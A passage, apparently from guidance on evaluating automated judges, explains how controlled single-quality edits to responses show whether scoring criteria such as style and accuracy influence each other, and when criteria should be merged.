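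An untidy layout lowers the accuracy score by 2 points, although the content is the same, while a factual error lowers the style score by only 1 point. Style therefore affects the accuracy score more than accuracy affects the style score. A correlation would not reveal this difference. The developer also doesn't need gold labels for the original responses, only confidence that each edit changed just one quality.

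For some pairs of criteria, no edit to a response can change one without changing the other. Removing a necessary step from a proof, for example, makes it both less complete and less correct, so a good judge should lower both scores. If a developer can't find or create responses in which two criteria differ, scoring them separately adds little information, and it may be better to define them more narrowly or merge them.
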